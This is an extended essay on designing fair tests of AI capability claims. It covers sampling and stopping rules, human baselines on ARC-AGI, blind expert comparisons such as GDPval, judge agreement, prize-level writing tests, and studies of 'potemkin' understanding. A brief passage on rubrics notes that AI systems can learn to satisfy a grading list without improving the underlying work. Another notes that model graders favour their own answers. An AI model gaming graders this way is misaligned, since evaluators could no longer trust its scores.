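Sceptics often prefer to choose the hardest cases they can think of. This is a good way to find out whether the system ever fails, but it doesn't measure how often. If a sceptic picks 20 bizarre kitchens and the robot fails in 15, its failure rate in ordinary homes could still be below 1%. Random sampling can measure how often a system fails, but it can miss rare failures. If one novel in 500 has a structure that always makes the system fail, a random sample of 299 will miss all such novels 55% of the time.

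Hand-picked cases can still be strong evidence if the opponents know how a good system would do on them. Kaur works this out for attempts to provoke harmful answers, and the same reasoning applies here. Suppose 90% of poor readers and 10% of good ones fall for a trick question. If a system avoids the trap, the odds that it is a good reader rather than a poor one rise ninefold. Getting as much evidence from routine questions, which poor systems fail once in 1,000 times and good ones once in 2,000, would take about 4,400 correct answers. But if good readers fall for the trick question as often as poor ones, avoiding it is no evidence of good reading. A sceptic who wants to use traps should therefore try them on competent people first. The random sample should decide a claim about reliability, and results on the traps should be reported separately.

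### Repeated attempts and selected successes

Suppose a system fails 5% of the time, and a company tests it in three separate batches of 20 trials and publishes only the best batch. The chance of at least one perfect batch is 74%, compared with 36% if the company runs only one. A reader who sees only the published batch cannot tell that anything is wrong. Testers can fix this by recording each trial, before it starts, in a log that both sides can inspect. An abandoned run then counts as a failure unless the rules excuse it.

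Researchers use "pass@k" for the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and "pass^k" for the share on which all *k* succeed. If a system succeeds in 60% of independent attempts at a task, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 8% chance of succeeding all five times. Pass@k suits a claim that the system can do the task at all, while pass^k better fits a claim that it does so reliably.

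Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of the 26 remaining customer-service tasks and 165 general-assistant tasks. Models often failed tasks they had solved on another run, even with deliberate randomness turned off wherever the model allowed it. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study does not cover the stronger systems released later in 2026. A model that fails the same task all five times gets full marks on their consistency measure, so a high score does not by itself show that a model reliably succeeds.

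Of two systems that average 83%, one may fail the same 17% of questions every time, while the other may fail each question 17% of the time. The models in NIST's analysis averaged about 83% on two tasks, but they answered a given question more consistently when solving word problems about small tables than when judging logical arguments. Trying again helps more when answers are inconsistent, provided that there is a way to recognize the right one.

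Repeating the same cases can't replace testing new ones, though. In an example by Miller where question difficulty is evenly spread, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. No number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

If a system makes several attempts and picks the best one itself, the whole process counts as a single trial, because the user would receive only the final result. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), models translated plain descriptions into SysML, a language for describing engineering systems, and an automatic checker sent errors back for correction. On the first attempt, 309 of 604 translations met the checker's rules. After corrections all 604 did, which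 gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate of the models and checker together. This bound covers only conformity to the rules, and a translation can conform without matching what the description meant. The 604 cases also came from four models. If each model received the same descriptions, there were only 151 different ones, and the bound for new descriptions would be nearer 2%.

### When to stop

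A tester who can decide when to stop has another way to pass a weak system. Suppose a believer tests a system with a 5% failure rate and checks the results as they come in. She will declare a pass if there have been no failures after 60 trials, at most one after 93, two after 124, three after 153 or four after 181. The system has no more than a 5% chance of meeting each pass mark, but almost a 12% chance of meeting at least one. With unlimited checks, it would be certain to pass eventually. A sceptic can exploit the same freedom by ending the test after an unlucky start.

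Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) call this "peeking" in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* and warn that it invalidates ordinary confidence intervals. The temptation is strongest where trials take a lot of work. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that robot researchers often manage only 10 to 60 trials per setting, because someone has to reset the scene each time. Adding a few trials when the result is unclear and then repeating an ordinary test is a form of p-hacking, which means reworking an analysis, often innocently, until it gives a significant result.

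The simplest protection is to fix the number of trials in advance. The alternative is a sequential test, which accounts for the repeated checks. Arviv and colleagues use a version from clinical trials in which the testers fix the number of checks beforehand and apply the same stricter threshold at each one.

Newer methods let testers check the results after every trial and stop whenever they like. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them as a bet against the hypothesis that the testers hope to reject. Suppose a tester who believes the system is reliable starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that it fails at least 5% of the time. Every success multiplies her money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and every failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or one fifth. These odds are fair if the system fails 5% of the time and unfavourable to her if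 it fails more often. Her chance of ever reaching $20 with such a system is therefore at most one in 20, however long she plays. With a perfect record she reaches $20 after 73 successes, whereas a fixed test needs 59 to bring the bound below 5%. She needs the 14 extra trials in exchange for being able to stop at any time, and she needs about 39 more successes to make up for each failure.

The sceptic needs a way to win too. If the test also ends when the believer's money falls to five cents, a system that fails 1% of the time has at most a one in 20 chance of losing. Two failures in the first seven trials would be enough to end the test this way. The test would take about 115 trials on average for a system that fails 1% of the time and about 80 for one that fails 5% of the time, whereas the fixed plan with similar guarantees always takes 181. With this second limit, the procedure is essentially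 the sequential probability ratio test that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, as *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that sequential methods reduced the number of trials needed to compare robot control programs by 25% to 35%. Arviv and colleagues cut the cost of testing 206 vision-language models by 80%, but part of that saving came from accepting less precise results, with a margin of 2.5 points either way.

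Sequential tests still require counting settings. A robot's 73 successes in one kitchen are evidence about only that kitchen, so the believer should place one bet per kitchen or per novel. The opponents also need a maximum number of trials and a rule for what happens if they reach it. If a system fails about 2.5% of the time, the believer's money tends neither to grow nor to shrink, so without a limit the test could go on for a very long time.

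## Comparison with people: which people, and who judges quality

Counting successes presupposes that someone can recognize a success, and many capability claims define success by comparison with people. A robot has to work as a "competent" cook, a system has to see in a novel what would be clear to "ordinary people", and the books it writes have to be "Pulitzer-caliber". None of these phrases specifies the people whom the system must match (the reference group), the conditions under which those people do the task, or the judge who compares the results. Opponents could fill the gaps like this:

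| Phrase | Reference group | Conditions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Competent" cook | People with a year of paid kitchen work | The same unfamiliar kitchen, ingredients and time limit | Diners who don't know who cooked |
| Clear to "ordinary people" | Randomly recruited adults who read a few novels a year | The same new book, with the text to hand | The readers themselves: an inference is clear if most of them make it |
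| "Pulitzer-caliber" | Authors of recent finalists | Whole books | Former jurors who don't know who wrote what |

Marcus and Brundage partly specify which people AI should be compared with. They describe four of their ten tasks as what one might expect of ordinary adults, two as needing expert abilities, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. If the groups follow the order of their list, writing obituaries is a task for ordinary adults. But an amendment requires the obituaries to match those in the *New York Times*, which few ordinary adults could do. A system that wrote better obituaries than nine out of ten adults could therefore meet the original description but still fail the amended test.

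### How the human baseline moves the bar

ARC-AGI-2 is the puzzle test that came before the games of ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025) published two human scores for it, 60% for the average tester and 100% for a "human panel".

That 100% means that at least two testers solved each puzzle within two attempts, not that any person or team solved them all. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and the organizers threw out any that fewer than two of them solved, so the panel's score had to be 100%. The two figures are compatible. If ten people each solve a random 60% of the puzzles, 99.8% of the puzzles will have at least two solvers. The rule also lets in some puzzles that most people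 can't do. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is still a 26% chance that two or more out of nine testers will.

Even the average depends on who does the averaging.

| Human baseline on ARC-AGI-2 | Score |
|---|---|
| Average tester on the 120 puzzles used to rank commercial models, estimated from a chart | 53% or lower |
| Average tester, according to ARC Prize's launch table | 60% |
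| Share of all attempts that succeeded, after selection of the puzzles | 66% |
| Success rate averaged over puzzles | 75% |
| Panel | 100% |

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports the 66% and 75%. The lowest estimate comes from a LessWrong forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, whose author thinks that easy practice puzzles inflated the 75% and knows of nobody who has solved all 120 ranked puzzles. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, above every average in the table. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize figure that Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. A sceptic could still truthfully say that this was below the listed human score.

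People's average score is the right baseline for the claim that AI solves these puzzles as well as an ordinary person, and AI has passed it. The panel's score shows that people can solve the puzzles at all. A fair comparison between AI and the panel would use a panel of AI models and count a puzzle as solved if any two of them solve it.

Test conditions also affect human scores. The 407 testers received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. As the LessWrong post points out, people paid this way earn most by skipping hard puzzles, so the average probably understates what they could do if they had to persist. The number of attempts also changes the score. In *H-ARC* (2024), a study of crowd workers on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the average on the evaluation set was 47.8% after one attempt, 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three. ARC Prize's launch table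 lists the human average on the older test as 64.2%, which matches the three-attempt figure, although AI systems get two attempts.

ARC Prize has since moved one of its baselines closer to the typical person. When scoring how few moves an AI needs on ARC-AGI-3, it used to compare the AI with the second-best human player on each level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 people, explains that a lucky early choice could set that standard, so ARC Prize now uses the median player. It still describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", again meaning that at least two people finished each one. In 15 of the 25 public games, fewer than half of the players finished. Testers can avoid much of this confusion by publishing the full distribution of human scores, so that readers can see what share of people a system beats.

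### Comparing work that has no answer key

Someone has to judge the quality of an obituary or a short story because, unlike a puzzle, it has no right answer. A blind paired comparison is usually the most convincing method.

1. A member of the reference group and the AI system each do the same job from the same brief, with the same sources and length limit.
2. An assistant removes names and file data and puts both pieces into the same format.
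3. Judges see the two pieces in random order, choose the better one or declare a tie, and then guess which one came from the machine.
4. Some pairs contain two pieces by people, so that the testers can see how the judges behave when no AI is involved.

The largest recent example outside fiction is OpenAI's GDPval, a set of 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared AI and human work on 220 of them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and produced the human work, which took about seven hours per task. Other experts from the same occupation then compared unlabeled files, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with the human work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, a later model.

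When ties count as successes, two equally good workers who tie in a share *t* of comparisons each score (1 + *t*)/2, so with 20% ties a score of 60%, not 50%, indicates equality. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore somewhat worse than the experts. GPT-5.5 was probably better, since equal workers would have to tie in 70% of comparisons to score 84.9%. The experts were also a strong reference group, because OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of the professionals who applied. However, the briefs contained everything a worker needed to know, whereas in most jobs finding that out is part of the work.

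Blinding was imperfect because, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, graders could have recognized OpenAI's models by their dashes, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Presentation may also have swayed the graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 14% of plain-text tasks but on 45% to 48% of tasks involving spreadsheets, PDFs and slides. However, the text tasks came from different occupations, so the model may have been worse at them. Retyping some of the polished files as plain text and having new graders compare them would show which explanation is right.

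In fiction, the choice of judges can reverse the result. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked three AI models and writers with master's degrees in creative writing to imitate 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The judges were 28 readers with the same degree and 516 general readers with a college education. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI, and a ratio below 1 means they favoured the human writer.

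| | Expert readers, style | Expert readers, quality | General readers, style | General readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models given instructions and examples | 0.16 | 0.13 | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| ChatGPT after further training on the author's books | 8.16 | 1.87 | 16.65 | 5.42 |

Someone sceptical of AI's abilities could cite the experts' verdict on the untrained models, while someone convinced of them could cite any result in the bottom row. The bottom row is more relevant to what AI can do with reasonable effort, because the extra training cost a median of $81 per author. But the models were asked to imitate authors, so the results don't show that a model could develop a style worth imitating.

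Some studies have many readers but few stories, which makes them weak evidence about stories in general. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, researchers had 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, sometimes with a false label. Readers often rated ChatGPT's stories higher, even though they valued human authorship more. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence's online quiz used eight stories of about 350 words each, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Asano and Bastos used a better design in *How Creative is AI writing?*. Their 58 readers ranked alternative endings to 25 Japanese stories whose first halves were written by people, so differences in premise could not decide the ranking.

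General readers may also favor texts that are easy to read. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) describes AI texts as often easier to understand and closer to readers' tastes. About 900 people who tried to identify the authors were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in another, and those who claimed a literary background did worse than the rest. So a judge's confidence that AI wrote a text is a poor reason to discard the judge's verdict.

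### Rubrics, panels and model graders

A rubric is a list of features that good work should have, with points for each. Experts write it before anyone sees the entries, and graders then mark each feature as present or absent. For a legal brief, the features might be that every cited case exists, that each case supports the point it is cited for, and that the brief addresses the best opposing argument. A rubric works well for the requirement in the Marcus–Brundage bet that a brief invent no cases, but badly for the requirement that it be persuasive, because a dull brief can have every listed feature.

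Systems can also learn to satisfy a list without getting much better at the work. In the GDPval study, GPT-5 lost many comparisons because of bad formatting. A prompt telling it to check its layouts reduced the share of slide decks with glaring errors from 86% to 64% and raised its win rate by five percentage points. This improved the product without adding to the model's knowledge of accounting or nursing. Evaluators can guard against this by hiding the list from the system, as *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) did when it measured the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy.

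Expert panels can notice things that nobody thought to list. Each member should read alone and record a verdict before the panel meets, because discussion corrects oversights but also lets one confident person persuade the others. A Chinese science-fiction contest in 2023 came close to a blind trial of such a panel. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that the organizer invited a story whose title and prose AI had produced over 66 rounds of prompting, and did not tell the judges that AI had written it. The story won second prize, but so did 17 others. About 90 of the roughly 200 entries won a prize of some kind, so the panel's approval was not hard to get.

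A panel's verdict on a story also doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the writer and how much to the AI. In 2026, three of the four winners in the general division of Japan's Hoshi award had used AI, but Yu notes that one had apparently used it only to name a fictional disease.

Model graders are AI systems that judge the work. Testers give a model the brief and both pieces, run each comparison in both orders because models can favour whichever piece comes first, and check a sample of the verdicts against human ones. Model graders are cheap enough to judge thousands of pairs. OpenAI's grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader agreed with people less often on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models favour their own answers.

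In *Joules-to-GDP*, three small models from different companies agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons, and one of them matched human experts on 23 out of 32. With so few checks, its true rate of agreement with experts could be from about 55% to 84%. The models' agreement with one another is weak evidence that they judge quality well, since they may share a bias toward the same kind of polish. Model graders are useful for sorting entries and finding mistakes, but a sceptic has good reason to reject them as the final judge of whether AI writes well.

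### How much the judges agree

Judge agreement is how often independent graders give the same verdict, corrected for chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which two judges agree and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree by luck.

Suppose two judges read 100 pairs and agree on 70, and each chooses the AI's piece half the time. By chance, both would choose the AI's piece in 25% of pairs and the person's in another 25%, so *p*ₑ, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.4, so the judges' agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. If each had chosen the AI's piece 80% of the time, they would be expected to agree on 68 pairs by chance, and agreeing on 70 would give a kappa of only 0.06.

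The 71% for GDPval's experts isn't directly comparable, because that measure gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other doesn't. Graders who chose win, tie and loss at random would score 56%. With that as the chance level, a version of kappa for ordered verdicts would be about 0.34, and if there were no ties it would be about 0.42. So experienced professionals agree with one another about as well as the two judges in the example.

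The meaning of a kappa of 0.4 depends on why the judges disagree. If one piece in each pair really is better and the judges make independent mistakes, 70% agreement means that each judge is right about 82% of the time. A majority of three such judges would be right 91% of the time and a majority of five 95%, so testers can fix the problem by adding judges. If the judges instead have different tastes, adding more of them measures the taste of a larger group but gets no closer to a correct answer. Testers can check by showing the judges some of the same pairs again a few weeks later, because judges who differ in taste will repeat their own verdicts but still disagree with one another.

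Careless judging helps whichever side is claiming equality. Judges who choose at random will rate any system as equal to any writer. If judges are right 82% of the time, a professional whose work is better in 70% of pairs will win only about 63% of the verdicts. A sceptic should therefore insist on including some pairs with a known difference in quality, such as a published story and a first-year student's, and on replacing judges who can't tell them apart. Low agreement on the AI pairs alone isn't a sign of bad judges, because people disagree more when the two pieces are close in quality. In GDPval, for example, graders agreed most about the weakest models.

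Suppose the judges pass this check and the AI wins 50 of 100 pairs. Its true win rate could still be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The result supports the claim that these judges see no large difference between AI and professional work of this kind and length. For a result to support "as good as a professional", the opponents have to agree on how large a disadvantage to ignore. If they accept a true win rate as low as 45%, they need about 270 independent pairs, even if the AI wins exactly half.

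### "Pulitzer-caliber" and "Oscar-caliber"

One way to test whether AI can produce prize-level writing is to enter its work for a prize, but the organizers may not allow it. From 2027 the Caine Prize for African writing excludes AI-generated text even if a person has rewritten it, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026). Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, objects even to a French prize created for machine-made novels. Entering AI writing secretly would be deceptive, and the result might be thrown out if the organizers discovered it.

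Winning a prize is also an unreliable sign of quality. Prizes are scarce, so most work of the required standard doesn't win one. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports that the prize received 7,806 entries. (After readers alleged that AI had written the winning story, the organizers examined the regional winners' drafts and notes and concluded that the writers had not used it.) Prize decisions are also partly social. In 2012 the Pulitzer fiction jury nominated three books and the board gave the prize to none of them, but that is little reason to think no American had written a Pulitzer-calibre novel that year.

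It is better to test whether qualified judges would shortlist the book without knowing who wrote it. In each round, former prize jurors could read twelve unpublished novels and choose three. Three of the novels would be by past finalists, eight by other published novelists and one by the AI system. The AI's makers would not be allowed to pick its best draft by hand, and the organizers would search for copied passages before the jurors started reading. If the jurors didn't favour the past finalists, the round would be void, because they can't recognize prize-level writing under these conditions.

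Suppose each past finalist's novel makes the shortlist 60% of the time, which leaves each of the other novels about a 13% chance. The opponents could run six rounds, with a new AI novel in each, and count at least three shortlistings as a pass. An AI that wrote like the ordinary novelists would pass 3.5% of the time, and one that wrote like a finalist would pass 82% of the time. The jurors would have to read 72 novels, which is a lot of work, but the bet's budget of a million dollars per task would cover it. Screenplays are shorter, so more rounds would be practical. The jurors should read unproduced scripts, because Oscar voters judge finished films, in which good acting can make up for weak dialogue.

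The evidence so far falls well short of this. Expert readers did prefer the specially trained ChatGPT, and a web novel won both the grand prize and the readers' prize in a Japanese fantasy contest in 2025. Yu reports that the novel's author said AI had produced most of it. But a web fantasy contest is not the Pulitzer, a person was closely involved, and a novel of 90,000 words is 200 times as long as the longest excerpt in the blind comparison. One of that study's researchers told the University of Michigan, in *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), that sustaining plot, character and pacing over a whole book was the bigger challenge. AI can produce a page that experts prefer to a trained writer's, but that doesn't show it can produce a book that would make a shortlist.

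### "Paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber"

Discoveries have one advantage over novels as test material, which is that specialists often agree on which problems are important before anyone has solved them. AI solved several such problems in the autumn of 2026. In October, OpenAI published AI-generated methods for multiplying whole numbers and computing the Fourier transform in very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In November, AI solved the two problems that Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) calls the two big open problems in optimization. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was also proved with AI that month. Marcus's count of "approximately zero" dates from 2 September, before all of these results.

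The Riemann hypothesis is the main reason to think they meet the bet's ninth task. Mathematicians had ranked it among their most important problems for over a century, so nobody can say that enthusiasts exaggerated its importance after AI solved it. A person who had proved it alone would have been a leading candidate for any prize in mathematics. The multiplication result also overturned most experts' belief that *n* log *n* was the best possible.

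On the other hand, there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the bet requires "scientific discoveries". Marcus and Brundage also list a separate task about mathematical proofs, which suggests that they meant the discovery task to cover the natural sciences. Solving a famous problem is also different from shifting a paradigm, which usually means changing the questions that researchers in a field ask. Prize committees often wait decades to see whether that has happened. For example, Peter Higgs published his prediction of a new particle in 1964 and received the Nobel Prize in 2013.

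"Nobel-caliber" is easier to judge than "paradigm-shifting." If mathematics counts as a science, the Riemann hypothesis reaches that level, and a judge who disagreed would struggle to name a better unsolved problem. "Paradigm-shifting" remains unsettled because it depends on what mathematicians do with the new methods over the next several years, but the bet ends in 2027. The judges could instead use an earlier sign, such as whether specialists not involved in the work have started projects that depend on its ideas.

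The judges would also have to decide whether the requirement of "little or no human involvement" was met. A machine-checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but not who chose the problem, suggested the approach or picked the promising attempt out of hundreds. To establish that, the judges would need the complete record of how people and AI systems arrived at the proof.

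## What a test of understanding can and cannot show

Judges can decide whether a proof is correct or an obituary is well written without asking whether its author understood anything. Saying that AI "understands" something seems to claim more than that its output is good. When a believer says that AI understands stories and a sceptic says that it only appears to, they may disagree about how well the systems answer questions, or only about what happens inside them.

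Many believers think that behaviour settles the matter. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Understanding a subject is what enables people to answer new questions about it.
2. A test of reasonable length can show that a system is able to answer new questions about the subject in general.
3. Anything with that ability has it because it understands the subject.
4. So a system that passes such a test understands the subject.

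The first premise is close to how teachers think. A teacher who suspects that a pupil has memorized a solution changes the numbers and asks again. The link isn't perfect, since a nervous pupil may be competent but perform badly, and a well-drilled one may pass by recognizing familiar types of problem. Still, few AI sceptics would deny that the premise is roughly true of people. Philosophers have mostly disputed the step from ability to understanding, while researchers who test AI have worried more about whether a short test can establish the ability.

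### The lookup table and the Chinese room

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that can hold a sensible conversation without understanding it. The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Suppose programmers with unlimited time record all the ones in which one party replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each new sentence, it does the same with the whole exchange so far, until the hour is up. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply.

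One objection to Block's lookup table is that nobody could build it. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations of 100 sentences, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. He is right about definitions, but someone betting on AI can rely on the weaker premise that no system anyone could build would answer enough new questions by looking up the answers. The size of the table is a good reason to believe that.

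A partial table of recorded replies is a more realistic danger than a complete one. Block points out that, with a few conversational tricks, it might do as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads things. He also imagines a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. A system that repeats critics' interpretations of a famous novel is also relaying other people's work, which is another reason to test with a new novel.

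Testing with new material does not answer the other famous objection, which the philosopher John Searle made in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined sitting in a room with English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the instructions he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program does nothing that he isn't doing, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. At most it produces what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls "as-if" understanding.

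Several standard replies bear on testing. The systems reply is that Searle is only part of the room, and the whole (the man, the rules and his notes) understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules, work in his head and still not understand Chinese. A defender can insist that his head would then hold two sets of abilities, and that the English speaker is no authority on the other one. The robot reply is that the symbols would acquire meaning if cameras and limbs connected them to the world. Searle answers that a camera would only send in more symbols. The other-minds reply is that people judge from behaviour whether other people understand, so they should judge machines the same way. Searle answers that he is asking what understanding is, not how anyone detects it.

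### Which dispute to bet on

Searle grants that the Chinese room's answers are perfect, so no list of questions could prove him right or wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his narrower conclusion is that a program can make a computer appear to understand language without producing real understanding. A test can address whether a system answers as someone who understood would, but not whether anything inside the system understands.

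Opponents who disagree only about what happens inside a system should not bet on its answers. A follower of Searle may expect AI to answer every question about a new film correctly, and if she bets against it, she will lose money on a prediction she never believed. To avoid this, both sides can write down the score they expect before they agree to a wager. If they both write 90%, they have nothing to bet on. Other sceptics think a lack of understanding will lead to wrong answers. Marcus seems to be one of them, since he asks for answers that go beyond the literal text and says that current systems fail to give them. A sceptic of this kind should be able to name the sorts of question the system will get wrong.

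Researchers can also study how a system arrives at its answers, which is evidence about Block's objection but not about Searle's. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of AI models as they worked on 1,600 new grid puzzles. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar states even when their exact rules differed. The states grouped much less by broader concepts such as "inside and outside". A pure lookup table would not be expected to group puzzles by operation, but the rulebook in Searle's room could be organized that way.

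### Exams borrowed from people

Opponents who agree to judge an AI by its answers still have to choose the questions, and the easiest source is an exam written for people. Such exams can be short because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

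In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) state this assumption formally. Let *f*\* be the correct way of sorting examples of a concept into valid and invalid ones, and let *F*ₕ be the set of all the ways people sort them. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that only *f*\*, out of all the members of *F*ₕ, gets entirely right. A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore have the concept. If language models can misunderstand in ways that no person does, a model may get every keystone question right and still sort other examples incorrectly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

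Specialists in mental testing have a related requirement called measurement invariance. Two test-takers with the same level of an ability must have the same chance of each score, whatever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that nobody has established this for people and language models, and compare an AI's score on a human test to the reading from a heart monitor strapped to a robot arm. They want researchers to stop using human tests on AI altogether, which goes further than their argument requires. As Mancoridis and colleagues accept, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions from the same source. It is doubtful, though, to infer from that score that the model can do everything else a person with the same mark could do.

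Human exams also tend to leave out questions that everyone can answer, because they don't separate strong candidates from weak ones. AI may get these questions wrong. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Both models have since had successors, but an examiner relying on school mathematics exams would not have suspected this weakness.

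### The Potemkin study

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then checked whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could also recognize examples of it, write one on request, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote a verse that didn't fit it.

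The published "potemkin rates" were 0.55 for recognizing, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. The first is not an ordinary error rate. Because guessing would give half marks, the researchers doubled it so that 1 means no better than chance, and the models were actually wrong about 28% of the time. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the LessWrong forum, complains that the doubling inflates the results. (The post halves all three rates, but the study describes doubling only the one for recognizing, so the models probably did fail at producing and editing about 40% of the time.)

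The post's more serious criticism is that the study has no human baseline, so it can't show that only machines make this pattern of errors. Students also memorize definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding even in people. The post's author still doubts that people would do as badly as the models did, and takes the results as some evidence that models generalize poorly. Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed the problem with definitions by also requiring a model to answer several recognition questions correctly before they credited it with understanding a concept. Under this stricter standard, the models' later answers were only modestly better.

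They also tested whether models agreed with themselves. A model first wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged its own text in a fresh session. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, in under 2%. But when the models had to write related questions, answer them and grade the answers, o3-mini's grades differed from what they should have been in about a third of cases. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different tests of one ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and should be distinguishable from scores for other abilities (discriminant validity). The two consistency checks gave such different results for o3-mini that they are probably not measuring the same thing.

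### Newer models

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the idea to five later models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, using 400 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving each puzzle, the models had to write its rule as a program, spot pairs of grids that broke the rule, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. They solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%.

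Part of that drop occurs simply because five tests give a model five chances to fail. To account for this, Beger and colleagues compared five different tests with five repeats of a single test, on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed. The varied tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials and the repeats in 20.2%. Without the task of inventing a pair, the rates were 15.0% and 14.4%, so the results support varying the tests, but only weakly.

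They also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer to another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. Low agreement is partly expected, because a program that is right in every case will always conflict with a wrong answer. Still, the figure shows that most of these errors didn't come from consistently following another rule that also fitted the examples. On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time, but nobody measured how often people would. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and stronger ones have appeared since.

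The number of questions per idea matters as much as their variety. Mondorf and colleagues tested models with downloadable weights on 1,600 puzzles, each with ten test grids. The most accurate model got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A believer and a sceptic could therefore quote different figures from the same test as measures of how well AI had understood the rules.

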